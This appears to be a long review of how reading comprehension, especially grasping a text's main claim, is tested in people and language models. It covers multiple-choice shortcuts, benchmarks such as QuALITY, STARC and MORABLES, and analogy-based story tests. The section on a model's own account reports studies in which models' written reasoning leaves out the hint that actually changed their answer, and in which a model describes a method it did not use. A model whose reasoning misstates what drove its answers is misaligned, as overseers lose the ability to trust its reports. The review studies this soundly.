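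The study group repeated the text about four times as often as the pleasure group, made about twice as many evaluative comments, and said more often that they lacked the knowledge to follow something. These differences were larger for the article than for the story. On this evidence, the study group seems much more engaged.

The tests of understanding did not support this. A week later, the study group recalled 10% of the clauses in those two texts and the pleasure group 6.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups also read two new texts silently and answered about 70% of the questions on them correctly. This may be partly because the study group repeated the text more but did not explain it more, and other research links explaining to better understanding.

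The absence of a difference is weak evidence, though. The gap in recall is about 0.6 standard deviations, which a study of twenty people will usually miss, and later research did find that people recall more when they read to study. The comprehension questions are also a poor test of whether readers grasped the main point. One of the new texts was an article about the AIDS virus, and only about three of its nine questions are about anything general. The others include what the pharaoh Ramses V died of (smallpox) and what "tulipmania" was, and a reader who remembered only the colourful details would do well on both.

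### Confidence about facts and themes

Readers who have missed a text's main point may not tell an interviewer that they are unsure. Pressley, Ghatala and colleagues (1990) note in *Being Really, Really Certain You Know the Main Idea Doesn't Mean You Do* that most theories of skilled reading assume that readers know when they have understood and when they haven't. Readers who believe they have understood have no reason to go back to the text.

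The same researchers tested this in two experiments, which Matuschak summarises in notes that share the paper's title, *Sometimes Adults Miss the Main Ideas and Do Not Realize It*. In the first, students read a passage, answered a question about it, and could then reread the passage if they thought their answer might be wrong. They generally used this option sensibly when the question was about a factual detail, but when it was about the theme, they rarely looked back, even if their answer was wrong. Those who did look back after a wrong answer ended up with the right one only half the time.

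In the second experiment, students rated their confidence instead. They were highly confident in most of their answers, including wrong ones, though they judged themselves slightly more accurately on short-answer questions than on multiple-choice ones. The students were willing to reread to find a fact, so laziness doesn't explain the results. The passages were difficult and lacked a strong structure, summaries or obvious topic sentences, so people may judge themselves more accurately on clearer texts.

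The difference between facts and themes makes sense. Someone who has forgotten how many minutes the Stanbeck gate had to spare knows they have forgotten, but someone who thinks the flood passage is about a brave baker already has an answer that fits everything they remember. If a benchmark collects models' confidence ratings, it should check the ratings for questions about the main claim separately, because a model whose confidence is well judged on factual questions may still be overconfident about the main claim.

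### What a model's own account reveals

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer loosely resembles thinking aloud, and an explanation that it writes afterwards loosely resembles a retrospective interview. A language model takes the words it has already written as input for the next one, so written reasoning serves as a kind of working memory and can help produce the answer. But the model also does a great deal of computation to produce each word, and none of that appears in the text. An explanation written after the answer cannot have helped produce it.

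In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, used to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is how a textbook explains addition and presumably how many people in the training data explained it.

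A model's written reasoning can also omit what determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

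A model's written reasoning is probably more informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. A capable model may not need it to find the main claim of a seven-sentence passage. It could settle on the claim, or on a salient detail such as the baker, before writing anything, much as Afflerbach's experts sometimes identified the main idea immediately. Any reasoning it then wrote would be closer to a justification of its answer than to a think-aloud protocol.

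### Testing the steps separately

Another approach is to test the parts of comprehension one at a time, without relying on the model's own account. *SCOP* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) divides comprehension into five skills and sets a task for each. The table gives the average accuracy of four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B.

| Skill | Task | Average accuracy |
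|---|---|---|
| Locating | Find the one sentence that supports an answer | 94% |
| Inferring | Find all the sentences that together support an answer | 37% |
| Connecting | Choose sentences to fill gaps in a text | 46% |
| Organising | Put subheadings in the right places | 32% |
| Selecting | Pick out the key sentences | 14% |

Of the five tasks, selecting is the closest to finding a main claim. 14% is a low score, but a model gets credit only if its choice matches the answer key exactly, so one wrong sentence out of several counts as complete failure. For the research papers in the test, a program builds the key by finding the sentence in the introduction most similar to each sentence of the abstract. A human expert could reasonably choose other sentences, and the results include no human scores for comparison. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models are far from expert-level comprehension,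 but this task does not establish that the models missed a text's main point.

Their comparison of answers with supporting sentences is more useful here. Models gave a right answer with the wrong supporting sentence on only 2% to 5% of the locating questions, but on 13% to 23% of the inferring questions. The rates are higher as shares of right answers. Qwen2 found the correct sentences for about 32% of the inferring questions and gave right answers with wrong sentences for another 22.5%. Even if it answered correctly every time it found the correct sentences, about two-fifths of its right answers came with the wrong support. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best on this measure, the same calculation gives at least a quarter.

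Xiao and colleagues blame shortcuts, and one of their examples may show GPT-4o taking one. The model had to place the subheading "How methane is measured" in a news article. The section on measurement begins with a sentence about the need for accurate emissions information, but GPT-4o put the subheading after that sentence, just before one that contains the word "measurements", so it could well have been matching words.

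Strict marking also explains some of the mismatches, since a model that cites the right sentences plus a harmless extra one counts as wrong. A more basic problem is that Xiao and colleagues treat the sentences a model cites as a reflection of its comprehension process, when a citation is only another answer the model gives. A model could reach its conclusion by a shortcut and then find the right sentences to cite, or it could understand the text and cite carelessly.

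### An interview about the flood passage

An interviewer can avoid part of this problem by asking what follows from the passage instead of how the reader understood it. In the example below, both readers have the passage in front of them, but one has followed the argument while the other has focused on the baker.

| Question | Reader who followed the argument | Reader who followed the baker |
|---|---|---|
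| What is the passage about? | A flood at Stanbeck and what other towns can learn from it. | A flood at Stanbeck and what other towns can learn from it. |
| What would change if the baker were removed? | It would be duller, and we'd lose the contrast with the news that nobody heard. The advice to towns would be the same. | It would lose its point. She's the one who shows how to cope. |
| What would change if the flood at Oxley were removed? | We'd lose the sign that keeping quiet has a cost. | Not much. That's a different town. |
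| What would the author reject? | That a gate needn't be reported if it held in the end. | That people are helpless in a flood. |
| A wall in a third town leaks but holds. What would the author want the town to do? | Tell other towns about the leak. | Thank the people who brought the sandbags. |

A benchmark that asked only the opening question would give both readers full marks. The questions about removal distinguish them better because they test how parts of the passage depend on each other. Without the baker, the passage still gives its reasons for publishing near-failures, while without Oxley it has less evidence that silence is dangerous. A benchmark should ask about both kinds of detail, because if every removal question concerned a dispensable one, a model could do well just by saying that nothing would change.

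Asking what the author would reject identifies readers who know all the facts but have drawn the wrong conclusion. Narvaez (1999), in *Using Discourse Processing Methods To Study Moral Thinking*, describes a sixteen-year-old who had carried out nine drive-by shootings in a year and who took the film *Boyz n the Hood* as an affirmation of his way of life. Most viewers took it as the warning the director intended. The boy might have recounted every scene accurately, but if asked what the director would condemn, he would probably have revealed his misreading.

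Asking a human reader a question can also change how they understand the text. A reader who had not considered the baker's role may begin to wonder about it when the interviewer suggests removing her, and the children in Walker and Lombrozo's experiments became better at finding a moral because someone asked them to explain. With a language model, a researcher can keep one question from affecting the answers to others by asking each in a fresh conversation, and can repeat each question as often as necessary.

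Two people should mark the answers independently, using criteria they wrote down beforehand and without knowing which model gave which answer. Coders can agree closely on unscripted speech if the categories are clear. In the study of reading purpose, two judges who coded the same think-aloud remarks had an agreement score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### Accounts put together afterwards

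A model may answer every question in this interview correctly without having had any of the answers in mind beforehand, because it can work them out on the spot from the passage and the questions. People can do this too. When Narvaez asked eighth graders and college students to recall stories about moral dilemmas, those with more developed moral reasoning were more likely to "recall" sophisticated arguments, including some that were not in the stories and that they had apparently constructed from their own way of thinking.

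Whether this matters depends on what the interview is for. If the aim is to find out whether a model can identify a text's main claim and tell it apart from a vivid detail, an answer worked out on the spot is good evidence. The question about the leaking wall tests this especially well, because no sentence in the passage answers it and the detail about the baker suggests a wrong answer. A model that answers it well has at least the ability, regardless of when it uses it.

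An interview is much weaker evidence about how a model reached an earlier answer. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice test and then explains, convincingly, that the passage is about publishing near-failures. It may have chosen the option for that reason or because the other options looked wrong, and the explanation would be the same either way. Models' stated priorities can also differ from their behaviour, as when they rate some points as important but put others in their summaries.

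A self-report may be most useful as a prediction. Ericsson and Simon were impressed by a 1993 study in which readers' remarks predicted how they did on separate measures of their understanding, and a researcher can test a model's self-reports in the same way. If the model replies that the main claim would stay the same without the baker, the researcher can remove the baker from the passage and ask for the main claim again in a new conversation. If the model now names a different claim, its earlier reply misdescribed how it read the passage, even though it was a sensible account of the passage itself.

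## Multiple-choice questions and the shortcuts they allow

Interviews take a long time to mark, so most reading benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a program can score instantly. But a reader who compares the options can often work out the intended answer without grasping the passage's argument, noticing its details or even seeing the passage. The simplest check is to remove the passage and count how many questions people or models can still answer.

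### People answering without the passage

Educational researchers have known about this problem since the 1930s. *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension* (Liang, 2019) reviews many of their experiments. In one from 1964, Preston gave 128 college freshmen 30 five-option questions without the passages. They averaged 8.34 right answers, where guessing would give 6. In the largest, from the early 1970s, Tuinman tested 9,451 children in grades four to six on five major reading tests. Their average scores without the passages ranged from 32% to 50%, where guessing would give 25%.

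The best-known experiments used the SAT, the American college entrance exam. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) found that undergraduates scored well above chance on its reading questions with the passages removed. Students who did well without the passages also tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were hard without the passages tended to be hard for ordinary test-takers too. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading section substantially measured things other than reading comprehension. A later study of the revised exam, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, judged more than 60% of its reading questions flawed in the same way.

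Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, studied how students answer reading questions without seeing the passages. They gave only the questions to 350 high school juniors, who beat chance but, as Education Week (1994) reported, did worse than students who had read the passages. In a questionnaire about their strategies, the juniors most often reported choosing answers that were consistent with the other questions, or using the whole set of questions and answers to reconstruct the missing passage's main theme. These strategies were also the most successful.

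The four statements about the flood passage in the opening section have this weakness. Someone who has never seen the passage can learn from the wrong statements alone that a gate jammed and that the public preferred a photograph to hearing about it. They could then fairly easily guess that the passage is about telling people when flood defences nearly fail.

Questions about the main idea seem especially easy to guess. Liang describes a 1974 study in which Pyrczak gave 71 students main-idea questions without the paragraphs, and 64 scored above chance. He had told half of the students that the right answer is often the most general one, but this advice made no clear difference, perhaps because the students already knew this. In a 1991 study by Katz's group, 126 undergraduates answered main-idea questions from the SAT without the passages. Some got the questions in a mixed order, to keep them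 from using clues in other questions about the same passage, but they did as well as the rest. Much of the help must therefore have come from the options or from what the students already knew.

In Liang's own experiment, with 343 students of English in Guangzhou, main-idea and vocabulary questions depended least on the passage. To measure this, she divided the share of people who answered correctly without the passage by the share who did so with it, and subtracted the result from 1. If 40% get a question right without the passage and 80% with it, the index is 0.5. A higher index means the question depends more on the passage, but the index doesn't correct for guessing. A four-option question that everybody gets right with the passage, and that people can only guess without it, has an index of 0.75 rather than 1.

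Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin defended the SAT by relating the difficulty of reading questions to 46 features of the passages and 19 features of the questions. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply by Katz's group, the passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variation in difficulty, while the question features explained little. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, also looked at how information in one question helps people guess the answers to others.

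Both sides can be right, because people who could guess an answer may still read the passage when they have it. Success without the passage shows that a test allows a shortcut and roughly how much the shortcut can raise scores, but not how often people use it. If nobody can answer without the passage, the passage matters, but readers might still be using its salient details instead of its argument.

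### Models given part of the input

Researchers can run the same check more easily on models. For *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) scrambled either the passages or the questions in five benchmarks, then trained and tested reading systems on the altered data. The table gives four of their results as percentages.

| Benchmark and task | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
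|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test: fill in a missing name in a story | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What: fill in a missing person in a news sentence | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN: fill in a missing name in a news highlight | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD: mark the words that answer a question | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On the Children's Book Test, which offers ten candidates per question, a system that never saw the story got half of the missing names right. For some types of missing word, another system did about as well with only the story's last sentence as with all twenty. Kaushik and Lipton thought CNN and SQuAD were better designed. CNN replaces names with anonymous labels, so a system cannot use what it knows about the people in the news. A system given only the question scored low on SQuAD, partly because it had to mark the answer in a passage it didn't have.

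None of these benchmarks is about main claims. For one that is, the informative test would be to remove the passage. Removing the question would reveal little, because the question is nearly always the same and a model can infer it from the options.

RACE, a large collection of English exam questions for Chinese schoolchildren, includes main-idea questions. In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to answer them. It got 82.9% right with the passage, 47.1% without the passage, and 40.0% with only the four answer options.

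Matching words between the options and the passage helps little on RACE questions. *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021) reports that a program that picked the option whose words were closest in meaning to those in the passage got only 27.3% on a sample of 800. Exam writers know about word matching and avoid rewarding it, but they find it harder to write three wrong options that sound as likely as the right one. General knowledge also helps test-takers, and in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) propose that test-makers use automated systems to measure how much it helps on a given question.

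Testing people cannot replace testing models when checking whether questions can be answered without the passage. Without the RACE passages, online volunteers guessed about 39% of the answers correctly and RoBERTa about 47%, but both were right on only 18% of the questions. That is about the overlap one would expect if their successes were unrelated (0.47 × 0.39 = 0.18). RoBERTa was apparently using different clues from the volunteers, so questions that people cannot guess may still be easy for a model to guess.

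### An argument test that rewarded the word "not"

A well-known case from 2019 shows how much such clues can help a model on a test of argument. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, the model reads a claim and a reason for it, then chooses between two candidate warrants, the unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim.

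BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reached 77% on this test, close to the 80% that people without training averaged. Niven and Kao (2019) were suspicious of this result because BERT had no obvious way of knowing the facts about the world that the arguments rely on. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, they found that certain words appeared more often in correct warrants. The most useful was "not", which appeared in only one warrant in 64% of items, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time.

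The word "not" is a weak clue alone. Using it whenever possible and guessing otherwise would give 57% accuracy on the whole dataset (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5) and only 52% on the part used for the final test. BERT must have combined it with other clues. When Niven and Kao hid the claim and the reason, so that BERT saw only the two warrants and had no argument to complete, its best score was still 71%. That rose to 75% when they restored only the reason and to 73% when they restored only the claim.

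Niven and Kao add those gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that clues explain the whole 77%. That conclusion is slightly doubtful, because each figure is the best of 20 runs and the gains may not be additive. Their other experiment gives much stronger evidence. They made a second copy of every item with the claim reversed, so the Google item now argued that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the other warrant became correct. Because each warrant is now right once and wrong once, a model that looks only at the warrants must score exactly 50%. BERT's best run on this balanced version scored 53%, and its average was 50%.

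Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That fairly describes a model trained on 1,210 examples in 2019, but it isn't evidence about current models. BERT learned the clues it used from training items in the same dataset. Developers now usually test a model with a handful of examples or none, so it has less chance to learn one benchmark's quirks. It may still be good in general at recognizing which statements sound true or wise.

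The balancing method would also work for main claims. The flood passage could have two answer options, that towns should publish near-failures and that they should replace the faulty make of gate. A second passage could argue for replacing the gates and have the same two options. A model that picks the same option both times, regardless of the passage, would then get exactly one of the two items right.

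### Forty-five seconds with a long text

Removing the text shows whether a question can be answered from its options alone, but not whether it can be answered by skimming. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) tested for skimming by limiting people's time. The benchmark has 6,737 four-option questions about stories and articles of about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Its 22 question writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read each text in full before writing questions about it.

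Five people then tried each question under a time limit. They read the question and the options, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords and another 5 seconds to answer after the text disappeared. If most of them got the question wrong, but people without a time limit could answer it, Pang and colleagues labelled it "hard" and paid the writer a bonus. About half of the questions got this label. People without a time limit got 93.5% of all questions right and 89.1% of the hard ones.

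This is a sensible way to catch questions that somebody can answer by finding a name or a striking phrase, but the hard questions don't necessarily require a grasp of the main argument. The readers without a time limit also rated how much of the text each question required. They chose at least a third of the text in only 26% of their ratings for hard questions, compared with 22% for easy ones. Many of the hard questions must be about particular points that are difficult to find quickly.

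The "hard" label does not show that salient details misled the hurried readers. If all five had guessed, there would be about a 90% chance that most of them were wrong, and the question would usually have counted as hard. Wrong answers clustered on an option about a vivid detail would be better evidence that the detail had attracted them. A time limit could also remove good questions about main claims from the hard set, since readers can easily find a claim in 40 seconds if it is stated in the opening paragraph.

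Models don't skim in the way people do, so the time limit has no direct equivalent for them. Pang and colleagues also tested models without the passage. The best model they tested got 55.4% right with 300 words of relevant excerpts and 43.3% with no text. Current models are far better, but the comparison is still worth making for each new one, because a score of 55.4% is 30.4 points above the 25% expected from guessing but only 12.1 points above the score without the text.

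### Wrong options tied to parts of the text

A wrong answer is more informative if the test-maker knows why someone might choose it. Berzak and colleagues designed STARC, a scheme for writing questions, around this idea. Each question has a "critical span", the part of the passage that contains the answer, and a "distractor span" elsewhere in the passage. Every option has a fixed relation to those spans. The table applies the scheme to the flood passage.

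| Option | Relation to the passage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Communities ought to make it known when their flood defences almost fail. |
| B | Misreads the critical span | Towns should report floods more readily than they do now. |
| C | Draws on the distractor span | A flood brings out people's courage and invention. |
| D | Sounds plausible but has no support | Towns should stop building houses near rivers. |

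Berzak and colleagues used the scheme to write OneStopQA, a set of 486 questions about *Guardian* articles. They revised any question that more than 60% of people in a trial could guess before reading, and kept the options similar in length. Without the passage, RoBERTa got 37.2% of the questions right, ten points fewer than on RACE but still well above chance.

RoBERTa answered 86.0% of the questions correctly when given the whole passage and 87.3% when given only the critical span, in which case it almost never chose option C. Its accuracy fell to 41.1% when it was given everything except the critical span, barely better than with no passage. The critical spans therefore contain what a reader needs to answer the questions.

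When RoBERTa answered incorrectly with the full passage, it most often chose B (8.9% of all answers), followed by C (3.0%) and D (2.1%). Online volunteers' wrong answers followed the same order, though they chose C more often than RoBERTa did (6.8% of their answers). Most of these errors came from misunderstanding the right part of the passage rather than using the wrong part.

Results on these questions do not show that salient details rarely mislead readers. The questions cover single paragraphs of 112 to 139 words on average and ask about points such as the purpose of a 1961 treaty on drugs. Such a question directs the reader to the right part of the paragraph, whereas a question about the main claim leaves the reader to decide what matters. The scheme also doesn't require the distractor span to be vivid. To test the effect of salience, a test-maker could base option C on the most vivid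 part of the passage for half of the questions and on a dull part for the other half, then compare how often readers choose C.

Removing the critical span would also work less well for main claims. If someone deleted the recommendation that towns publish near-failures, the reasons for it would remain, including the remark that engineers can fix a weakness only if they hear of it. A good reader could still infer the claim, and the test-maker might wrongly conclude that the question was guessable.

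### Fables with four wrong morals

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can identify the message of a whole text. It contains 709 fables and short stories, mostly from the Western tradition and averaging 133 words, each with a moral from its author or a later translator. The model has to pick this moral over four wrong options that the researchers built. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat for a promised reward, and the wolf tells her that getting her head back unharmed is reward enough. The moral is to expect no reward for serving the wicked.

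Each fable has four kinds of wrong moral. The examples in the table are the wrong options for the fable of the wolf and the crane, each matched to a kind based on its wording.

| Wrong moral | How Marcuzzo and colleagues made it | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar-character | Took the moral of another fable with similar characters | Nothing is worth more than liberty. |
| Trait-injected | Took another fable's moral and added adjectives that describe this fable's characters | Unity is good, and "ungrateful dissension" is "brave and slavish". |
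| Feature-based | Had GPT-4o write a moral from the characters' traits alone | Gratitude turns pain into promise. |
| Partial-story | Had GPT-4o write a moral from the first 10% of the story | Desperation makes allies of enemies. |

Five native English speakers with graduate-level education checked the results. For each fable, two of them independently chose a moral, or several if they found them equally good. Marcuzzo and colleagues reviewed every fable on which both chose wrongly, and replaced at least one option in 152 of the 709 fables. They also removed some original morals for expressing outdated values.

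The table shows how often some of the models chose each option, in percent. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

| Model | Correct | Partial-story | Feature-based | Similar-character | Trait-injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6 | 13.1 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
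| Mistral 7B | 28.4 | 29.3 | 20.4 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

All the models saw one worked example first. Most scored several points lower without it; GPT-4o, for instance, scored 78.0%. The accuracy table gives no human score, so it is unclear how much room for improvement a score of 85% leaves.

The partial-story moral was the most common error for every model in the table. It accounted for about half of the mistakes by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, compared with the quarter expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Marcuzzo and colleagues infer that models rely too much on how a story begins and don't take in the whole plot.

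There are at least two other explanations, one of which is that the partial-story moral is sometimes partly right. Desperation does bring the wolf and the crane together, and the moral fails only because it leaves out the betrayal. A model that picks it may have read the whole fable and judged the lesson badly, like a reader of the flood passage who settles for the claim that the public prefers charming photographs.

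The other is that the partial-story moral may be the best-written wrong option. The similar-character moral belongs to a different story, and the adjectives added to the trait-injected one often make it absurd. GPT-4o wrote the two most popular wrong options from scratch, and both read like proper morals. An average fable has fewer than six sentences, so its first 10% is one sentence at most. GPT-4o was told to invent a small twist if the story was very short, so some partial-story morals may be based more on what it invented than on the opening.

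Showing models the five options without the fable would help to separate these explanations. If they still preferred the partial-story moral to the other wrong ones, that preference would have little to do with the fable's opening. It would also help to test a moral that GPT-4o writes from the last sentence. If models chose that one just as often, they would not be favouring beginnings.

Marcuzzo and colleagues report results without the fable only for a preliminary task, in which models chose between the real moral and its opposite, such as "Honesty is the best policy" and "Dishonesty is the best policy". GPT-4o got 97.6% right with the fable and 89.8% without it. The opposite of a wise saying usually sounds foolish, and many of the morals are familiar proverbs. Marcuzzo and colleagues sensibly left these opposites out of the main benchmark, but the result shows that a model can score highly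 just by picking the option that sounds more like a moral.

### Judging one moral at a time

A model can choose the best of five morals without rejecting the other four outright, so Marcuzzo and colleagues also presented each moral separately and asked whether it was the fable's moral, true or false. This gives 3,545 statements, a fifth of them true.

GPT-4o accepted 91.6% of the real morals (recall), but only 51.8% of the morals it accepted were real (precision). Its accuracy was 81.3%, hardly better than the 80% it would have got by answering "false" every time.

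The precision is low partly because there are four wrong morals for every right one. The published figures imply that GPT-4o accepted about 650 of the 709 real morals and about 600 (21%) of the 2,836 wrong ones. That is nearly one wrong moral per fable on average, but on the five-option test it chose a wrong moral for only 16% of the fables. So it often ranks the real moral first while also accepting another.

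Some of this leniency may be reasonable. A fable can have more than one lesson, and Narvaez and colleagues deliberately included two correct messages in each of their lists for children. The human checkers chose the best moral, which is a different task from judging whether each wrong one is false on its own. If they judged each moral separately as true or false, their answers would show how many of the 600 acceptances were mistakes.

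### When none of the morals is right

In another variant, Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options", which then became the right answer to every question. GPT-4o chose it only 30.1% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 17.3% and Llama 3.3 70B 12.5%.

A model might avoid this option because it classifies one of the wrong morals as correct, or because it tends to give a definite answer. To find out which, Marcuzzo and colleagues took each wrong moral a model chose here and checked whether the model had also accepted it in the true-or-false test. GPT-4o had done so in 78.6% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 62.3%.

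The remaining cases are the basis for their statement that the best models contradict themselves about 20% of the time. That percentage is a share of only the questions on which the model failed to choose "none". Across all fables, GPT-4o picked a moral it had separately rejected about 15% of the time (0.70 × 0.21), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so about 31% of the time. A habit of picking a moral rather than "none" could explain these choices. But for about 55% of fables, GPT-4o chose a wrong moral that it had also accepted when judging it separately, which suggests that its main problem was accepting morals too readily.

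The drop from 84.0% to 30.1% is weak evidence that GPT-4o had used a shortcut to get its earlier answers. A reader who understands a fable might still choose the closest available moral, especially if "none" is an unusual answer in such tests. A test that offered "none" on every question, but made it correct on only some, would show how often a model chooses it when a good moral is available.

### Altered fables

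The last variant changes the fables. Marcuzzo and colleagues swapped characters for similar ones, such as a volcano for a mountain, and gave characters traits from another fable. They also added empty statements such as "A fact is a fact" at the beginning or end. When they added traits or empty statements, they also added a matching wrong moral to the answer options. For instance, they paired "It is what it is" with the advice to accept things as they are.

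| Change to the fable | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 73.6% |
| Characters swapped | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Traits added | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| Empty statement at the start | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Empty statement at the end | 80.0% | 68.9% |
| Empty statements at both ends | 75.7% | 65.0% |

With all the changes together, GPT-4o's score fell 12 points to 71.7%. It chose one of the added wrong morals for about 11% of the fables, which could account for most of the fall. The larger number of options had little effect, since GPT-4o scored 73.1% when Marcuzzo and colleagues cut the list back to five.

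These are conflict items, and the results suggest that a sentence with no content can lead a model to choose the wrong moral. But the results are harder to interpret because the sentence, "It is what it is", comes at the end of the story. Fables traditionally put the moral there, so a reader has some reason to take the sentence as the lesson. Putting it in the middle of the story would be a fairer test, because it would not look like a moral.

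### Remembering the moral

Marcuzzo and colleagues name memorisation as the benchmark's main limitation. Most of the fables are old and easy to find online, often with the moral attached, so the models have probably seen many of them in training. Swapping the characters lowered GPT-4o's score by less than two points, which shows that it wasn't just linking particular animals to particular morals. But the model could still have recalled the moral from the plot, because a story about a volcano that gives birth to a rat is recognisable as the one about the mountain that gives birth to a mouse.

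They also suggest that the larger drops on the altered fables may be a sign of memorisation, but the opposite seems at least as likely. A model that recognises a fable and remembers its moral can ignore a sentence at the end that adds nothing, but a model working out the moral from the text might take that sentence into account.

Asking models to write the moral removes the clues in the options, though not the risk of memorisation. The human raters gave GPT-4o's morals an average of 3.83 and Llama 3.3 70B's an average of 3.66, on a scale where 3 means that a moral captures part of the message and 4 means that it fits well. The two models are much closer on this task than on the multiple-choice test, where they are ten points apart. One fable's original moral is that straws show which way the wind blows, meaning that small signs can reveal something larger. A model wrote instead that how strangers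 see you predicts how people closer to you will see you, which fits the story but stays too close to its details.

The models tested here are now well behind the best ones, and current models may get nearly all of the fables right. Marcuzzo and colleagues warn that it would take considerable effort to tell whether a higher score came from better reasoning or more memorisation. They suggest writing entirely new stories, which no model could have seen with a moral attached.

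## Matching stories by their message when the details point elsewhere

A model choosing from a list of morals can pick the one that sounds wisest without reading the fable. A test-maker can avoid this by asking which of several whole stories has the same message as one the model has just read. The options then don't have to state a message, and the wrong story can share characters and events with the original story, as several vignettes did in Narvaez's study of children.

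### Shared details and shared relations

Tests of this kind for language models rest on a distinction from the psychology of analogy. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) proposed that people interpret an analogy by matching the relations between things in two situations, even if the things themselves are entirely different. In her theory, relations that form a connected system count for more than isolated ones.

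Suppose a nurse spots a tenfold overdose minutes before a patient would have received it. The hospital files her report and tells nobody, and a year later another hospital gives the same overdose. The events in this story are related in the same way as those in the flood passage, though it has no river, gate or cake. In both, a disaster almost happens, the people in charge keep quiet, and the same thing then goes wrong elsewhere. A story about a baker who takes a cake to a regatta by canoe has only surface similarity to the flood passage, because it shares some of the people, objects and actions but not the relations between them.

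A story can share the details, the relations, both or neither, and each combination has a name.

| | Similar details | Different details |
|---|---|---|
| Same relations | Near analogy | Far analogy (the hospital) |
| Different relations | Near disanalogy (the regatta) | Far disanalogy |

Similar details do not spoil an analogy if they fit the matching relations. But Gentner and Kurtz (2006) point out that these details can dominate when there is little relational structure to match, as in "The road is a silvery ribbon". People then see a resemblance in appearance rather than an analogy.

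Details also affect what people remember. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) describes an experiment in which people read one set of stories and, a week later, another. The new stories mostly reminded them of old ones with similar details, even though people consider a match sounder when the relations correspond. The encyclopedia article *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports that researchers later disputed the general claim that memory works this way. The dispute matters little for the tests below, because the model is given all the stories when it chooses.

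### From proverbs to a test

To build such a test, researchers need many stories with known messages. In *ePiC*, Ghosh and Srivastava (2021) paid 166 online workers to write 2,500 short stories, ten for each of 250 English proverbs. They told the workers not to mention the proverb and to avoid its words. As a result, two stories for the same proverb share barely more vocabulary than two stories for different proverbs (an average overlap of 0.107 against 0.098, where 1 means identical vocabularies).

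Ghosh and Srivastava also tried to find matching stories with Sentence-BERT, which represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists. For each story, three of the 999 others shared its proverb. The story with the closest embedding was one of those three only 6.6% of the time, though a random pick would succeed 0.3% of the time.

Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) made these stories into *ARN* (Analogical Reasoning on Narratives), a test of 1,096 triples. Each triple has a query story and two candidates, and the model must choose the candidate that better matches the query's high-level message. Only the right candidate has the same proverb as the query. Either candidate can be near (similar to the query in its details) or far.

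To find the wrong stories, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list every story's characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations, then used Sentence-BERT to compare the lists. A wrong story is near if it resembles the query on at least three of these five elements, and far otherwise. The far correct story is the one with the same proverb as the query that Sentence-BERT rated least similar to it.

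Stories that shared the query's proverb and also resembled it in detail were harder to find, because ePiC's writers had chosen very different topics for the same proverb. Sourati and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5 to draft new ones from the proverb and a rewording of the query's details. The drafts did not reliably convey the proverb, so the researchers edited them by hand.

Here is a triple with a far right story and a near wrong one, in shortened form:

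- Query: Johnny has too many projects and too little time. He works as hard as he can, and his boss notices and offers him a raise and his choice of future projects.
- First candidate: A woman spends days in bed crying after a break-up. A friend persuades her to go to a party, where she meets a man. Tomorrow is their second anniversary.
- Second candidate: A man has worked hard for ten years without a pay rise. He asks his boss for one, gets a curt refusal and decides to do as little as possible from then on.

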